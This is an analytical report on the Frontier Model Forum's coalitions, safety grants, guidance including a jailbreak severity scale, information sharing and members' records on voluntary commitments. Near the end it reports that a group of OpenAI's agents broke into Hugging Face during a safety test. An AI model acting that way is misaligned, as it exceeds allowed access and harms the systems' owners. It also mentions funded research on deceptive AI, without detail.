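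Of the Forum's six members, Meta has joined the first of these coalitions, and Microsoft and Amazon have joined the second. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said at the launch of the AI Alliance that AI is better when companies develop it openly. Five months later, according to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*, he praised the Forum as a place for sharing safety practices. These companies evidently see no contradiction in belonging to both kinds of group. OpenAI and Google joined neither coalition, but both signed Nvidia's open letter supporting open weights in July 2026, although they were not among its first signatories, and Anthropic did not sign it.

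Signing commits a company to little, however, and the three companies that joined neither coalition plan to set up their own standards body. If governments come to rely on that body, its entry rules will matter more to small developers than the Forum's do. The open coalitions also can't replace the Forum's confidential work, because a group that anyone may join is a poor place to describe an unfixed weakness. But they can write public guidance, and EleutherAI belongs to one of them, though it could not join the Forum.

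## Has the Forum met its aims, and is membership a sign of safety?

A small, closed group is easier to defend if its work is good. The Forum has done some work under each of its three mandates.

### Research

The Forum's main contribution to research is the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which supports outside researchers. The money came from the Forum's four founders, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* describes two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. The second, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

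Together the two rounds come to about $9.2 million. The Forum puts the total at more than $10 million, so it presumably includes some smaller grants or running costs. The fund has been slow. It opened the first round in April 2024, and the Forum did not announce the second group of grantees until December 2025. Part of the delay may be due to the Meridian Institute, which managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing and the Forum took over.

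The fund's best result so far is probably the Virology Capabilities Test, built by a team at the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus lab work. A model that scores high might also help someone with bad intentions. Regulators, academic researchers and companies' safety teams can get the questions, so a government could use them to test a model from a company outside the Forum.

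In 2023 the founders promised a public library of tests, but this one is not fully public. That is sensible, because its subject is dangerous and developers could train their models on published questions. A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, has written about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and is waiting for a review of whether they are safe to publish.

These tests serve the founders' aim of independent, standardised evaluation. But $12 million is little for a group that includes Google and Microsoft, especially since philanthropists paid part of it. The themes of the two rounds also leave out interpretability and scalable oversight, two of the six research topics the founders chose in 2023.

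### Guidance for developers

The Forum has been more productive as a publisher. By July 2026 it listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, all free to read. The technical reports deal with frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards, and what those safeguards are. The first four reports, from 2025, cover capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and assessment by outsiders. The fifth, from February 2026, covers advanced cyber risks.

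The Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks. That overstates its role, since Anthropic published one in September 2023, before the Forum had an executive director. The Forum's main contribution was to compare the companies' approaches and describe what they had in common. That work now matters to other firms too, because New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to describe in detail how they handle each part of their framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). The Forum's reports are an obvious starting point for a company writing its first framework, so the six members have some influence over how their competitors comply with the law.

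The guidance is often tentative. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. One from May 2025 describes an emerging industry consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it may need more testing or stronger safeguards. Guidance based on consensus is unlikely to be much stricter than the most reluctant member will accept.

The Forum's method for rating jailbreaks, released in November 2026, is more specific and covers those that unlock a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a technique unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the technique is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a severity tier. The Forum argues that without a common scale, two companies may rate the same weakness differently and spend time on minor problems while serious ones wait. *New framework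 grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the method to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

A shared scale for rating jailbreaks would help anyone who has to defend a model, including companies outside the Forum. Nobody yet knows how well this one works, because the Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members". Outsiders can therefore suggest changes but have no vote on them.

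### Advice to governments

Between September 2024 and March 2026 the Forum filed five public comments, all with US federal bodies. It also held an event alongside the AI summit in France in February 2025. Its most prominent policy work came on 4 June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

In that testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that the latest models' skill at cyberattacks followed a trend that had been visible for almost two years. He cited the Forum's policy against lobbying and promised to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", but he then listed priorities that would all suit the member firms. He wanted policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. He also wanted clear guidance on what companies may tell one another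 under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could see information that companies give the government voluntarily.

The Forum's claim is correct in the legal sense, because US disclosure law does not treat testimony to a congressional committee, or comments filed in a public proceeding, as lobbying contacts. But telling lawmakers which institutions to build is an attempt to influence policy, which is lobbying in the everyday sense. At least the Forum does it openly, so critics can read its argument and respond.

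The policy does not bind the members, who pursue their own interests in Washington. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want to create (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman was one of the main early donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, over thirty times the Forum's yearly revenue. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the fund's aim as discouraging AI regulation. Members give up little through the Forum's restraint when they and their executives can spend on this scale elsewhere. They also disagree so much about regulation that they would struggle to lobby together.

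### What the members tell one another

The agreement of March 2025 is the Forum's most distinctive achievement, and outsiders can see the least of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, such as groups trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

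The Forum says its mandate is to share information among industry, civil society and government, but the companies that signed its information-sharing agreement are its own members. Meserole told Congress that all six companies are parties to the agreement and called it voluntary, so a company can presumably keep an embarrassing discovery to itself. The US government gets some similar information through separate arrangements with individual developers. The Forum says it wants its own system to support cooperation with others over time.

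Everyone else gets the Forum's general publications, including a February 2026 progress update on the scheme and a May 2026 brief on incident reporting. A Forum brief from March 2025 proposes three levels of access to the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some only for trusted experts, and some that companies should keep private.

Because of this secrecy, a smaller developer whose model has the same weakness may not hear of it until a member or the Forum makes it public. The 2025 annual report gives neither the number of warnings members have exchanged nor a case in which one prevented harm. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the agreement was worth the 20 months it took to reach.

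### Whose interests the work serves

The virology test and the jailbreak scale are useful to anyone who tests or protects a model. The information-sharing agreement helps members first, though the public also gains if the most widely used models become harder to abuse.

The Forum's February 2026 brief on adversarial distillation is a harder case. Distillation is adversarial when a rival trains on a model's outputs on an industrial scale and against the provider's terms of service. In his testimony, Meserole made the safety argument that copying transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so foreign rivals can catch up faster, and anyone can misuse a copy that its developer releases openly. He told the subcommittee that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" without a parallel effort against distillation.

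The danger is real, but this overstates how much copying contributes to it. An openly released model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether its developer copied it or trained it from scratch. Distillation affects safety mainly by making such a model cheaper to build and available sooner. But the commercial damage comes entirely from copying, because a rival gets cheaply what a member spent a great deal to build. The member firms would therefore want to stop distillation even if it posed no danger to the public. That doesn't make the Forum wrong, but its claims about distillation are worth checking against those of people who don't sell access to models.

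### How members score on their promises

The best evidence that membership goes with better behaviour is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025), which scored the 16 companies that had made the commitments by the end of 2024. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models or pays people who report flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

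The average score was 53 percent. The six Forum members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

| Company | Score | Made the commitments | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
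| Meta | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 36.7% | July 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13.3% | July 2024 | No |

The gap between members' and other companies' scores is large, and only a little of it comes from the scoring method. Seven companies earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, mostly because they were in the Forum. If all six members earned that point, removing the question would leave them at about 73.6 percent and the others at 41.7 percent.

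The Forum's effect is harder to separate from that of signing early. The members are six of the seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023, when the White House picked out the leading developers. Only Inflection signed in July and stayed out of the Forum. It makes a poor comparison because Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, so Inflection's low score is weak evidence that early signing isn't enough.

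Size alone does not explain the result either, because Apple and Nvidia are also very large and scored far lower. The members all build or sell the most advanced general-purpose models. The commitments were written for such companies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments fit other signatories badly. For example, a company that mostly uses other firms' models has few model weights of its own to protect. The Forum admits only companies with the resources to develop or deploy frontier models, so its members would probably have scored well without the Forum.

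The Forum might still have helped by publishing advice on how to keep such promises, but it had published only eight briefs by the study's cut-off, and its technical reports began almost four months later, in April 2025. Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only seven months at the cut-off, scored lowest of the six. This would fit the idea that membership improves a company over time, but they may have been weaker to begin with.

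The study also measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Companies get no credit for precautions they don't disclose, and they can earn a point for a protection that their other practices undermine. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The Forum requires applicants to publish their safety guidelines, so its entry rules favour companies that would do well in an assessment based on public documents.

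Even the members' records have large gaps. Meta was one of 11 companies that scored zero on protecting model weights. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, an aim the Forum has dropped.

### A second opinion

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index draws on expert judgement as well as published policies. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its founders, Tallinn, helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. For the third edition, from December 2025, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies. The institute reported a clear divide between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top and the other five. Meta was in the lower group, with xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

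The index included four Forum members, split between its stronger and weaker groups of companies. The gaps between the two groups were widest in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, all subjects on which the Forum issues guidance or runs a scheme. Meta had been a member for a year and a half by then. If membership reliably raised a company's standards, the effect should have appeared first in those three areas.

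Scoring better than competitors is also a low standard. The institute found that none of the eight companies had an explicit plan for controlling AI smarter than humans, and that their practices fell short of emerging global standards. Membership is therefore decent evidence that a company builds leading models and publishes safety policies, but weak evidence that it is safer than another leading developer and no evidence that it is safe enough.

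### When a member falls short

The Forum has published no penalties, so it has few ways to press a member that breaks its promises. It could criticise the member publicly, but members' appointees run the board, and none of the Forum's publications seems, judging by the titles, to assess an individual company. It could also cut the member off from the shared warnings, but that would make the member's models less secure and so harm the public.

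A recent incident shows how little the public learns. A group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, according to a report by The Information relayed in 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. There is no public sign that the Forum investigated.

Stronger powers would also raise a legal problem. If the Forum ordered a member to delay a model, competitors would be deciding together when one of them may sell a product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors that November whether existing law allows AI companies to agree to slow down for safety, or whether they would need special protection. While that question remains open, a cautious lawyer would advise the Forum to issue only guidance.

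This helps explain why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Straits Times reported that in July 2026 he called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. Stan reported that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and 李 reported that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

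None of the companies has publicly explained why the Forum could not do the job. One likely reason is that Meta opposes the idea and could use its seat on the Forum's board to obstruct it. The new body would also have more to do than the Forum. Besides the standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, its planners want it to spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, which would address the weakness that Wang and colleagues identified. The planners are still debating whether it should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think has too few resources.

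The planners have not settled who may join. They don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most open-source developers, though these could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. The authority itself would set the benchmarks for how capable is enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become another barrier to entry, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the authority had launched or published any terms of membership.
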